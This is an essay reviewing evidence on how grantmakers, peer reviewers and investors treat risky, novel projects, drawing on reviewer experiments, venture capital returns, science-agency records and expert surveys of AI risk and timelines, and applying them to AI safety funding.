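Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, about a third of whom had published on these diseases, and assigned each 15 proposals at random. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, and the twelve proposals with the best average scores won $2,500 each.

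A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, which the experimenters compared with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own field. The most distant evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.9 points after adjusting for how generously each evaluator scored in general. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so this is good evidence that expertise itself lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, because the effect grew steadily with closeness and did not jump for the work that competed most directly with the evaluator's own.

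Novelty is harder to test, since nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. The experimenters measured it by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. After they controlled for topic, the applicant's publication record, the number of references and several other features, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel. Without these controls, the difference was 0.25 points, and the margin of error included zero.

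Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls remove other differences that had hidden the penalty, and they found that adding more controls didn't shrink the penalty. They may be right, but the larger figure is much weaker evidence than the result on expertise, because it comes from 689 scores of at most 72 proposals, and controlling for individual keywords leaves few proposals that differ only in novelty. With the same controls, scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Proposals for human intelligence amplification would presumably belong in that fifth.

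Even if evaluators do penalize novelty, the penalty might be deserved. The experimenters never observed what the proposals would have achieved, and they concede that very novel work may have a lower average payoff. Evaluators also had to give each proposal a single score, so we can't tell from the scores whether they noticed a small chance of a huge success. Boudreau and colleagues wonder whether evaluators can see such a chance, because evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones.

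### Seeing other people's scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how evaluators respond to other reviewers' scores. They recruited 369 evaluators for 97 proposals in two medical competitions, one offering prizes of up to $1,000 and the other grants of up to $50,000. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then change their own score. The experimenters had invented the ranges and assigned them at random.

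Evaluators who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, both compared with people who saw scores in line with their own. Part of this gap comes from the design, because somebody who had given a top score could never see a higher one. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise was 0.56, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. The gap widens to 0.91 against 0.51 when Lane and colleagues control for each evaluator's habits and original scores, but that comparison uses only 305 scores and both figures are imprecise. Low scores probably influence evaluators more than high ones do, though perhaps not by much.

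In the second competition, the experimenters also asked evaluators to explain their decisions. Those who had seen low scores mostly wrote about the proposal's merits, while those who had seen scores like their own more often just said that they were confident or that everyone agreed. One evaluator who had given a 5 saw scores ranging from 1 to 3 and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not dealt with a confounding factor and that the clinical impact would be minimal. No other reviewer had pointed this out, so the low scores alone had prompted the evaluator to look for a flaw.

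In 160 cases, the invented range happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. A quarter of these evaluators lowered their scores, 9% raised them, and the rest left them unchanged. Of the 15 proposals that would have won on the first scores, only nine would still have won on the revised ones.

Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores may favour conservative projects, but they didn't measure how risky any project was. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that risky proposals have more visible weaknesses than safe ones. This seems likely if, for example, the risky proposal is a plan to relocate whistleblowers and the safe one is another set of evaluations.

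The result complicates the advice to ask other funders why they turned a project down. Their reasons may reveal a real danger, but learning only that they rejected it could lead a grantmaker to look for faults. Grantmakers can partly protect themselves by writing down their own judgement before they ask.

### Averaging the scores

Many agencies average reviewers' scores. At the NIH, a panel of about twenty people scores each application, and officials mostly fund applications in order of average score until the money runs out. Averaging works well when reviewers make independent mistakes, because these tend to cancel, but it doesn't correct a mistake that they all share.

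If an ordinary proposal and a strange one are equally good, but every reviewer takes a point off the strange one, it can still score higher by luck. Suppose scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.7, roughly as they did in the experiment on novelty. With one reviewer for each proposal, the strange one scores higher about 34% of the time. With ten reviewers each, this falls to 9%, because averaging more scores reduces the random variation while the one-point penalty stays the same.

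Reviewers also can't express a fat-tailed payoff on a ten-point scale. Suppose nine reviewers think a project is worth 1 and the tenth thinks it is worth 200. The average of their opinions is 20.9, but the tenth reviewer can't give more than 10, so the average score is 1.9, and an ordinary project that everyone rates at 6 ranks well above it. The funder might still be right to prefer the ordinary project, because the tenth reviewer may have made the largest error rather than understood something the others missed.

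Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked scientists whether disagreement among reviewers should count in a proposal's favour. The 313 participants, all past NIH grant winners, ranked hypothetical applications that combined real abstracts with scores from thirty invented reviewers. Variance here means the spread of those scores. It differs from the variance of a project's results, since reviewers can all agree that a project is a long shot.

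On average, the scientists would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores rose by 1. In one comparison, two projects both averaged 6.3, but reviewers disagreed much more about one. The NIH's method would rank both near the middle, while the scientists' preferences would put the disputed project at the 63rd percentile and the other at the 44th. Specialists in a proposal's subject favored disagreement among reviewers more than outsiders did.

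These preferences are fairly mild. A typical difference in average score had about ten times as much influence as a typical difference in variance. Adopting the scientists' preferences would change roughly 5% of funding decisions, and adopting the specialists' preferences would change roughly 10%. Carson and colleagues also asked 250 other scientists to choose four projects out of ten and then cut one. They tended to cut a project that reviewers had disagreed about. When a larger budget let them add a fifth project instead, they showed no particular interest in disputed ones.

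Unlike the evaluators who revised their own scores, these scientists gave low and high scores about equal weight. Perhaps people treat criticism differently once they have committed to an opinion. Carson and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of real competitions by Jerrim and de Vries, in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%, even if the other reviews were good.

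The choices were hypothetical, and only 9% of the scientists contacted finished the exercise. A bonus for disagreement also would not have picked out the novel proposals in the medical school competition, because reviewers disagreed no more about them than about ordinary ones.

### Golden tickets and partial lotteries

Some foundations have tried giving reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one person fund a project over everyone else's objections. Unlimited tickets would work like letting any one funder approve a project, which would save many good strange projects from rejection but also let through many harmful ones. Giving each reviewer one ticket a year would reduce both numbers. When Carson and colleagues published their paper, Franzoni and Stephan were running an experiment on decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder.

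In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weakest proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, sometimes after choosing a few outstanding ones directly. The case for a lottery is that small differences in score mean very little. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the proposals using only the score from the reviewer whose expertise was closest to each one, proposals moved by an average of 32 places out of 150.

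A lottery among top-scoring proposals reduces the effect of a shared prejudice without removing it. For example, 100 equally good proposals, 20 of them strange, might compete for 20 grants. Each gets one score, with the same one-point penalty for strangeness and the same spread as before. On average, funding the top 20 scores would support about 1.8 strange proposals, a lottery among the top-scoring half would support 2.5, and a lottery among all 100 would support four. If the scores do reflect merit, a lottery discards some of that information, and a wider lottery discards more.

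Lotteries could also supply evidence that experiments on reviewers lack. Those experiments can show that expertise or other people's opinions changed a score, but not whether the rejected projects deserved money. When chance decides between similar proposals, a funder can follow the winners and losers for years to see what difference the grants made. This would work best for projects with frequent, measurable results. It would be very slow for bold AI safety projects because successes are so rare. The funder would also have to screen out harmful projects before the draw.

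### Pay that tolerates early failure

After choosing a project, funders can still influence risk-taking through the terms of the grant. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, studied this with 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In the main experiment, each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district. That strategy worked reasonably well, but players could earn more by moving the stand near the school and making large changes to the product.

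The experimenters randomly assigned people to different kinds of pay. Some earned a fixed wage, some earned half of all their profits, and others earned half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures cost them nothing. Two more groups had this last contract, but their game would end after ten rounds if early profits were too low. One of these groups would receive compensation if that happened.

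| Pay | People | Share at the best location in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | over 80% |
| The same, with a threat of early termination | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with the threat and compensation | 78 | 65% |

People who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe, and the more risk-averse among them did worst. People on a fixed wage could experiment without losing pay, but they were less systematic than those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of the other group. Tolerance of failure worked best when people also stood to gain from eventual success.

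The threat of termination is like a short grant that a funder will renew only if early results look good. Players could meet the profit target safely by following the old manager's advice, and many seem to have done so. A researcher with six months of funding may likewise choose a project that will produce a presentable paper by month five. A longer grant, or a promise of some support after an honest failure, might encourage bolder work from the same person.

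However, Ederer and Manso designed the game so that a better strategy existed and people could find it within 20 rounds. The experiment therefore can't show whether exploration is worthwhile in AI safety, where a better strategy may not exist. Players' choices about their lemonade stands also couldn't harm other players. Tolerating failure is less attractive when failures can hurt people outside the project, and a large reward for success could encourage the gambling that worried critics of impact markets. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with a planned end date of April 2026.

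### From medical reviewers to AI safety grantmakers

The medical evaluators scored anonymous proposals, with several evaluators for each. AI safety grantmakers, by contrast, are few and often know the applicants. Many have also read the same arguments about how AI will develop. Some, such as Manifund's regrantors, decide alone, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund consults several recommenders.

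When one grantmaker decides alone, no scores are averaged and colleagues' scores don't influence the decision, so an applicant with a strange project needs to persuade only one person. But applying to several grantmakers may not help much if they share a worldview. If five grantmakers all think mass outreach is hopeless for the same reason, all five will reject a proposal for it, and the fifth rejection adds little information. If half the variance in reviewers' errors comes from shared beliefs, even the average of a hundred reviewers has a typical error 71% as large as one reviewer's. Using AI models as reviewers could have the same problem, because many copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes.

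The finding about expertise might favour weird projects. A grantmaker who used to run evaluations will see the flaws in an evaluation proposal, but may miss those in a plan to enhance human intelligence. It is unclear how far this generosity extends, because even the most distant evaluators in the experiment were accomplished medical researchers reading about medicine.

The largest difference is that the medical evaluators were judging how much good a project might do, while AI safety grantmakers also have to consider whether it could make a catastrophe more likely. If an experiment found that grantmakers scored novel projects lower, that could reflect a prejudice against novelty or a reasonable fear of harm. To separate the two, an experimenter could ask them for separate estimates of the benefit if the project succeeds, its chance of success, and the damage it might do.

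Any such experiment would be difficult because there are few grantmakers. If 20 of them each scored 15 proposals, there would be 300 scores, compared with 2,130 in the medical school experiment. If the scores were similarly noisy, even a one-point effect would be only about twice its standard error, and the experiment would fail to detect it about half the time. A fund whose staff already read applications together could start with less work by keeping the scores they give before and after each discussion.

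## Past records: venture capital and science agencies

The experiments on reviewers measured only scores, but venture capitalists and science agencies keep records of how what they funded turned out, and some of these records cover decades.

### How skewed venture returns are

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and make most of their money when a company goes public or is acquired. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, collected the results of more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that almost two-thirds of them lost money and only about 4% returned ten times the investment or more. Levine and many other investors had used a rule of thumb that a third of companies lose everything, a third return the money and a third do well. Investors put less money into the losing deals than into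 others, but those deals still received 51% of the capital, according to the firm's figures in Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*.

Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has records of the individual deals those funds made. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that about 6% of the deals produced about 60% of the total returns. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was about 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. The great funds also lost money on more of their deals than the good funds. The comparison sorts funds by how well they turned out, so it doesn't show that taking more risk improves returns. Funds that took the same risks but never found a big winner are among the bad ones, which also lost money often.

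In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) measured the tail of the return distribution using 1,808 early-stage deals on AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups. Among the deals that made money, returns followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.3. (Othman reports 2.3 because his convention adds 1.) With that index, the top 1% of winning deals would supply about 35% of all the winners' returns.

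That share is very uncertain, because a tail index depends on a small number of extreme results. If Othman had fitted the index to 100 deals, its margin of error would run from about 1.05 to 1.55, and the top 1% of deals could supply anywhere from 80% to 20% of the returns. Researchers also disagree about the type of curve. Othman rejected the lognormal distribution, in which extreme results become rare faster, because it implied that the best deal in his data, a return of over 100 times, was virtually impossible. But the economist John Cochrane found that a lognormal described the returns in other venture data well.

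### The case for investing broadly

Othman simulated investors who each picked ten of the 1,808 deals at random. Putting the same amount into every deal beat 66% of these investors before fees and 74% after fees on both sides. Most of the ten-deal investors missed the few enormous winners, while those who held one did extremely well. Since they picked at random, their average return before fees was the same as the return from buying every deal, so a risk-neutral funder would gain nothing from investing broadly.

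Othman had gone further a year earlier in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), advising seed investors, who provide some of a start-up's first outside money, to back every credible deal. He estimated that seed returns have such a fat tail that their mean is infinite. In that case, spreading money across independent gambles improves the odds of reaching any given payoff. In his simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors did better than they would have by backing everything, even with some skill at picking deals.

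This advice depends heavily on what counts as "credible". Othman told Kauffman Fellows in *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that credibility is very hard to judge, since a seed deal may consist of two people, a slide deck and six months of part-time work. He has since described a limit to the strategy. As an investor moves from the best start-ups to the worst, prices fall, but the chance of a great result falls faster, so below some point adding more deals no longer raises the average return. A funder who backs every strange AI safety proposal could pass that point quickly.

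A startup's popularity with investors doesn't help much in predicting the largest returns. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, sorted more than 6,000 first funding rounds from 2015 to 2021 by how highly investors had valued each company. In the most expensive tenth, 54.9% later raised money at a price at least 10% higher, compared with 48.5% of the rest. But returns of ten times or more showed no pattern across the ten groups. The most expensive tenth ranked fifth for such returns, and the cheapest ranked sixth.

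This finding reflects prices as well as foresight. The most sought-after start-ups may well become better companies, but investors pay more for their shares, which cancels much of the advantage. Funders of AI safety projects don't pay more for a project because it is popular. A funder who passes over a popular project for a neglected one therefore gains only if someone else would have funded the popular one anyway. This reasoning is behind Coefficient Giving's search for ideas that other funders find weird.

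### What venture returns leave out

Investors see a private company's value only when it raises money, goes public or finds a buyer, and successful companies do these things more often. When Cochrane corrected for this bias, his estimate of the average return fell from 698% to 59%. Databases can make the bias worse. Othman argues that PitchBook, a rival of AngelList, often adds a company's early rounds only after the company becomes well known, so many failures never appear. AngelList records deals as they happen, but Othman's 2020 sample left out companies that had neither exited nor changed in value, and it included unrealized gains. He reports that other reasonable ways of choosing the sample gave similar results.

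A larger problem with comparing AI safety funding to venture capital is that a venture investor can't lose more than the stake, while a grant can do more harm than the money it wastes. CFA Institute (2026) describes a hypothetical portfolio of 100 deals, of which 60 return nothing and one returns 50 times its cost. If the deals are the same size, the 60 failures together cost the investor 60 stakes. But if the deals were grants and one of the 60 failures also did harm worth 50 stakes, that harm would cancel the portfolio's best result, however well the funder had diversified. Start-ups can also hurt people who never invested in them, but investors' returns don't include that harm.

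Venture capital data support the claim that a few successes can repay many worthless projects, but they don't measure how often a bold grant does serious damage.

### Scientists with time to fail

Science agencies don't earn returns, so researchers who study them usually count citations. The best-known comparison is between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. HHMI gives selected scientists long-term funding, tolerates early failure, and lets them change direction. The NIH's usual grants have shorter review cycles and fixed deliverables, and are hard to renew if the project fails.

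Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group and measured how each group's output changed. HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. It was also associated with 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

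Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, those scientists should have had more hits without more failures. However, flops rose by about the same proportion as papers did, so the chance that any one paper would flop hardly changed, while the chance that it would be a hit rose by roughly 40%. That looks more like a longer upside tail, which is what a funder would most want, than a wider spread in both directions.

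Selection makes the comparison difficult, because HHMI tries to choose people who are about to do outstanding work and the weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. An HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige, either of which could attract citations even if the scientist takes no more risk than before. Nintil, a blog that discusses research funding, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a programme for a narrow elite could expand. Azoulay has also said it isn't clear how well the model would scale.

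The result agrees with the lemonade-stand experiment, which Manso also helped run. That experiment randomly assigned which participants could fail early without losing pay.

### Novel papers and slow recognition

A funder who tolerates early failure still has to decide when to judge the work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined how long novel papers take to attract attention. A paper counted as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight given to combinations that were harder to make. Citations to novel papers varied more than citations to other papers. Highly novel papers were more likely to be in the top 1% by citations, and later papers that built on them were also more likely to become highly cited.

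Moderately novel papers became significantly more likely to be top-cited only when Wang and colleagues counted citations over at least nine years (LSE, *Bias against novelty in science*, 2016). Agencies and universities often count two or three years of citations, over which a novel paper can look worse than a conventional one. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

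These papers were all published in journals, so novel projects that produced nothing publishable are missing. The real spread of results is probably wider than the citation counts show, and the average is probably lower. Citations also measure attention, not correctness or usefulness, and a paper with an unusual reference list may not contain an unusual idea.

Slow recognition matters more because agencies don't wait for it. The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, runs for a few years before the scientist has to apply for renewal. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) measured the riskiness of these grants in four ways: whether the work had extreme results, disrupted earlier research, moved away from the scientist's own past work, or stood out from the rest of its field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower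 rates, even with controls for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

An earlier version of the study covered 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, according to Azoulay (2023). A sample this large makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove selection bias. The data include only grants that the NIH funded, so they can't show whether reviewers also penalised risk in first applications. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal after a risky project failed. The penalty might also be deserved if the risky grants had less promise left. Azoulay wants the NIH to open its application records and run randomised trials of changes to its peer review.

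### Letting applicants choose the topic

Funders influence risk before anyone applies, by deciding how narrowly to define what they want. The US Air Force has a programme that pays small businesses to develop new technology. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the product. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose whatever they thought the Air Force might need.

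In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind of competition. Suppose the Air Force funds every proposal that scores 80 or more. A firm that scores 81 is probably much like one that scores 79, but only the first gets the money. If firms just above the line do much better than firms just below it, the award is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, is far less prone to selection bias than comparing all winners with all losers, since the winners usually had better proposals to begin with.

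Winning an open award made firms more likely to sell technology to the military outside the small-business programme. It also led to more patents and venture funding. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on new technology and mainly made firms more likely to keep winning awards from the same programme.

Comparing firms just above and below the cutoff shows how an award affected them, but it provides little evidence about the strongest applicants or the unusual ones that scored far below it. It also can't fully explain why the two programmes differed. Open competitions attracted less established firms, which may have had more to gain from an award. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness had an effect beyond changing who applied, though firms were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of competition.

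Firms can also propose ordinary projects in an open competition, so an open topic doesn't guarantee a risky project. But an AI safety funder who publishes a list of research questions will mostly receive answers to those questions, and the Air Force results are a good reason to keep some money for ideas that aren't on the list.

### Disputed projects and early exits at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, gives individual managers more power than the NIH does. Outside experts review each proposal, but program directors have wide discretion over which ones to recommend. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the directors serve renewable three-year terms and must recommend ending projects that don't meet expectations.

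Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared ARPA-E directors' choices among proposals from 2009 to 2015 with what reviewers' scores alone would have selected. About half of the funded projects were chosen despite low scores. Directors tended to choose proposals that experts disagreed about, and they seemed to prefer ones that reviewers called creative. These were actual funding decisions, whereas the scientists in the survey of NIH grant winners only said that they would give disagreement a little extra weight.

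These choices did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. This is encouraging but isn't evidence that the disputed projects did better. Nobody can observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved, and the early outputs of energy research may be a poor guide to which technology will matter in twenty years. The directors also managed the projects they picked, so good management could have made up for poor choices.

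Directors can respond to what they learn after a project starts by expanding, cutting or ending it, or by changing its timetable or budget (Goldstein and Kearney 2020, *Know when to fold ‘em*). They review progress with the researchers every quarter, and Goldstein (2017) describes a constant threat of termination if a project misses its goals. This is Weitzman's search problem in practice, because an agency that can stop failures early can fund more long shots.

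ARPA-E and HHMI seem to contradict each other, since ARPA-E threatens to end failing projects and HHMI tolerates early failure. In the lemonade-stand experiment, the threat of early termination made people explore less. The two approaches may suit different work. An engineer can often tell within a year that a battery design won't store enough energy, whereas a biologist exploring a new question may have no results for several years. Funders could also end a failed project but keep paying the researcher. None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same kind of work.

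People disagree about whether ARPA-E's start-ups do better than others. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says it is important to compare them with less risky projects because critics assume that high-risk projects waste more public money. An agency spokesperson objected that her study had missed start-ups that grew out of university research.

### Pulling the goalie too late

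A hockey team that is losing near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes it more likely to score but leaves its own net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie* (2018), Asness and Brown calculated when a coach should make this switch. Sport is an unusually clean test of risk-taking because everybody knows the score, the time left and the value of winning.

Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* describes a hockey model in which each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds when both goalies are in place. When the losing team pulls its goalie, its chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.3%, so on average its final score gets worse. But a team gets the same number of league points whether it loses by one goal or two, so the coach should care only about the chance of catching up.

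These rates imply the following chances for a team that is one goal behind with six minutes left.

| When the team pulls its goalie | It scores next | Its opponent scores next | Nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| With one minute left | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| With six minutes left | 28% | 62% | 10% |

Asness and Brown's full model also includes what happens after the next goal. Under this model, a team that is one goal behind should pull its goalie with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, according to iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*. Newswise reports that National Hockey League coaches in 2018 usually waited until less than two minutes remained, and often until the last minute.

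Asness and Brown think coaches wait too long to pull the goalie because they are protecting their reputations, not because they misunderstand hockey. If a coach pulls the goalie early and the opponent scores into an empty net, everyone can see whose decision caused the goal. A coach who waits and loses by one goal has done what other coaches do, and nobody sees the games that pulling the goalie earlier would have saved. According to Benefits Canada's *Pulling the Goalie and Investment Decisions*, Asness and Brown apply the same reasoning to investment managers and connect it to Keynes's remark about the safety of failing conventionally.

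The estimated size of the mistake depends on the model. Coaches mostly pulled their goalies very late, so there is little evidence about scoring rates when a goalie is pulled with five or six minutes left. Opponents might play differently with that long to shoot at an empty net, and the extra attackers might tire. The model also doesn't test whether blame explains the delay, since habit could produce the same delay. NHL teams had begun pulling their goalies earlier by late 2018, which could mean that coaches had learned something or that pulling a goalie early had become easier to defend.

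### Applying these records to AI safety

A hockey coach who pulls the goalie at the wrong time loses one game out of a long season, and over many seasons a statistician can work out whether the strategy helps. AI safety funders can't replay the arrival of advanced AI to test their strategies. They also don't know whether the world is already on course to survive. If it is, funding a project that is bad on average but has widely varying outcomes puts that survival at risk, much as pulling the goalie while ahead risks a win.

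The point about blame may apply more directly to AI safety funding. If a strange project embarrasses the field, people will know who paid for it, but nobody can point to the catastrophe that an unfunded project would have prevented. This could make grantmakers too cautious even if they accept hits-based giving in principle. It would also make them try harder to avoid embarrassment than to avoid less visible harm, such as research that slightly speeds up AI development. A funder could weaken this incentive by judging grantmakers on the reasons they wrote down beforehand as well as on the results.

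Venture capitalists can recognise a hit by the money it makes them. In AI safety, a funder would have to judge whether a research programme or a campaign lowered the risk, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose one project in a hundred is a hit, and assessors recognise 80% of hits but mistake 5% of the other projects for hits. Only about one in seven of the apparent hits would be real, so a funder who gave more money to the apparent hits would mostly be rewarding projects that only looked successful.

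Funders could instead count papers, changes in company policy or new laws, but these measures have the same weakness as citations. They also favour work that produces visible results quickly.

Short timelines make this worse. If the median wait for transformative AI is five years and the chance of arrival is the same each year, there is about a 29% chance that the wait will last the nine years that moderately novel papers needed to stand out. Othman also told Kauffman Fellows that the extreme tail in seed returns appears only after a start-up is a little over five years old, because the largest winners need that long to grow. An AI safety organisation that has to build up staff and influence may face the same limit, so its payoff could have a thinner tail than a start-up's because it has less time. A whistleblower's disclosure or an agreement between governments could have a large effect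 much sooner, and venture returns are a poor guide to how often that happens.

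## Surveys: what experts believe about AI risk and timelines

Critics say grantmakers don't act on their own p(doom) and timelines, so those estimates matter. The large surveys cover AI researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, but none reports grantmakers' answers separately. The surveys are still the best guide to how common different beliefs are.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

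Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the fourth survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a 10% response rate. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

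In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave much higher numbers. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. In 51% of those answers the probability was at least 10%, and in 26% it was at least 25%.

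The median was 5% in 2023, but opinion has moved less than this doubling suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a mean that was already 16.2% in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

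AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the 2023 question gave similar results, with a median of 10% on one and 5% on the others. It was responding to some readers' suspicion that the result came from one oddly worded question. The low response rate is a harder objection to dismiss. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias in 2023, but nobody can know what nonrespondents think about extinction. AI Impacts also believes that its sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

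Self-selection can change the answer a lot. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question before the event started, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey, with slightly different wording. A grantmaker who mostly talks to people at such events could easily come to think that a p(doom) of 50% is normal.

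The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports much lower numbers for a differently defined catastrophe. Its panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for separate answers for a scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

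| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10%. They cover a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but not a permanent loss of human control without deaths.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is close to AI Impacts' result, though even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

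Some surveys use "catastrophic" for far smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so an expert could agree with these estimates and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

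### When they expect transformative AI

Timelines depend even more on the wording. AI Impacts asks some researchers when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2042 and the second by 2098. The gap was wider in 2023, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

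The surveys show more clearly that expected timelines are shortening than when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. The forecast date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio notes that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in the eight years to 2024. The most recent of these answers are nearly two years old, so they don't reflect later developments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Its demanding definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree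 before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the median answers, which is only approximate, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A funder who shared these beliefs would not expect even odds of AGI until the late 2050s.

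The panel may be too slow to update. The institute also asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is close to the forecast, which had more than seven months left to run, though this is only one benchmark and software is where AI does best.

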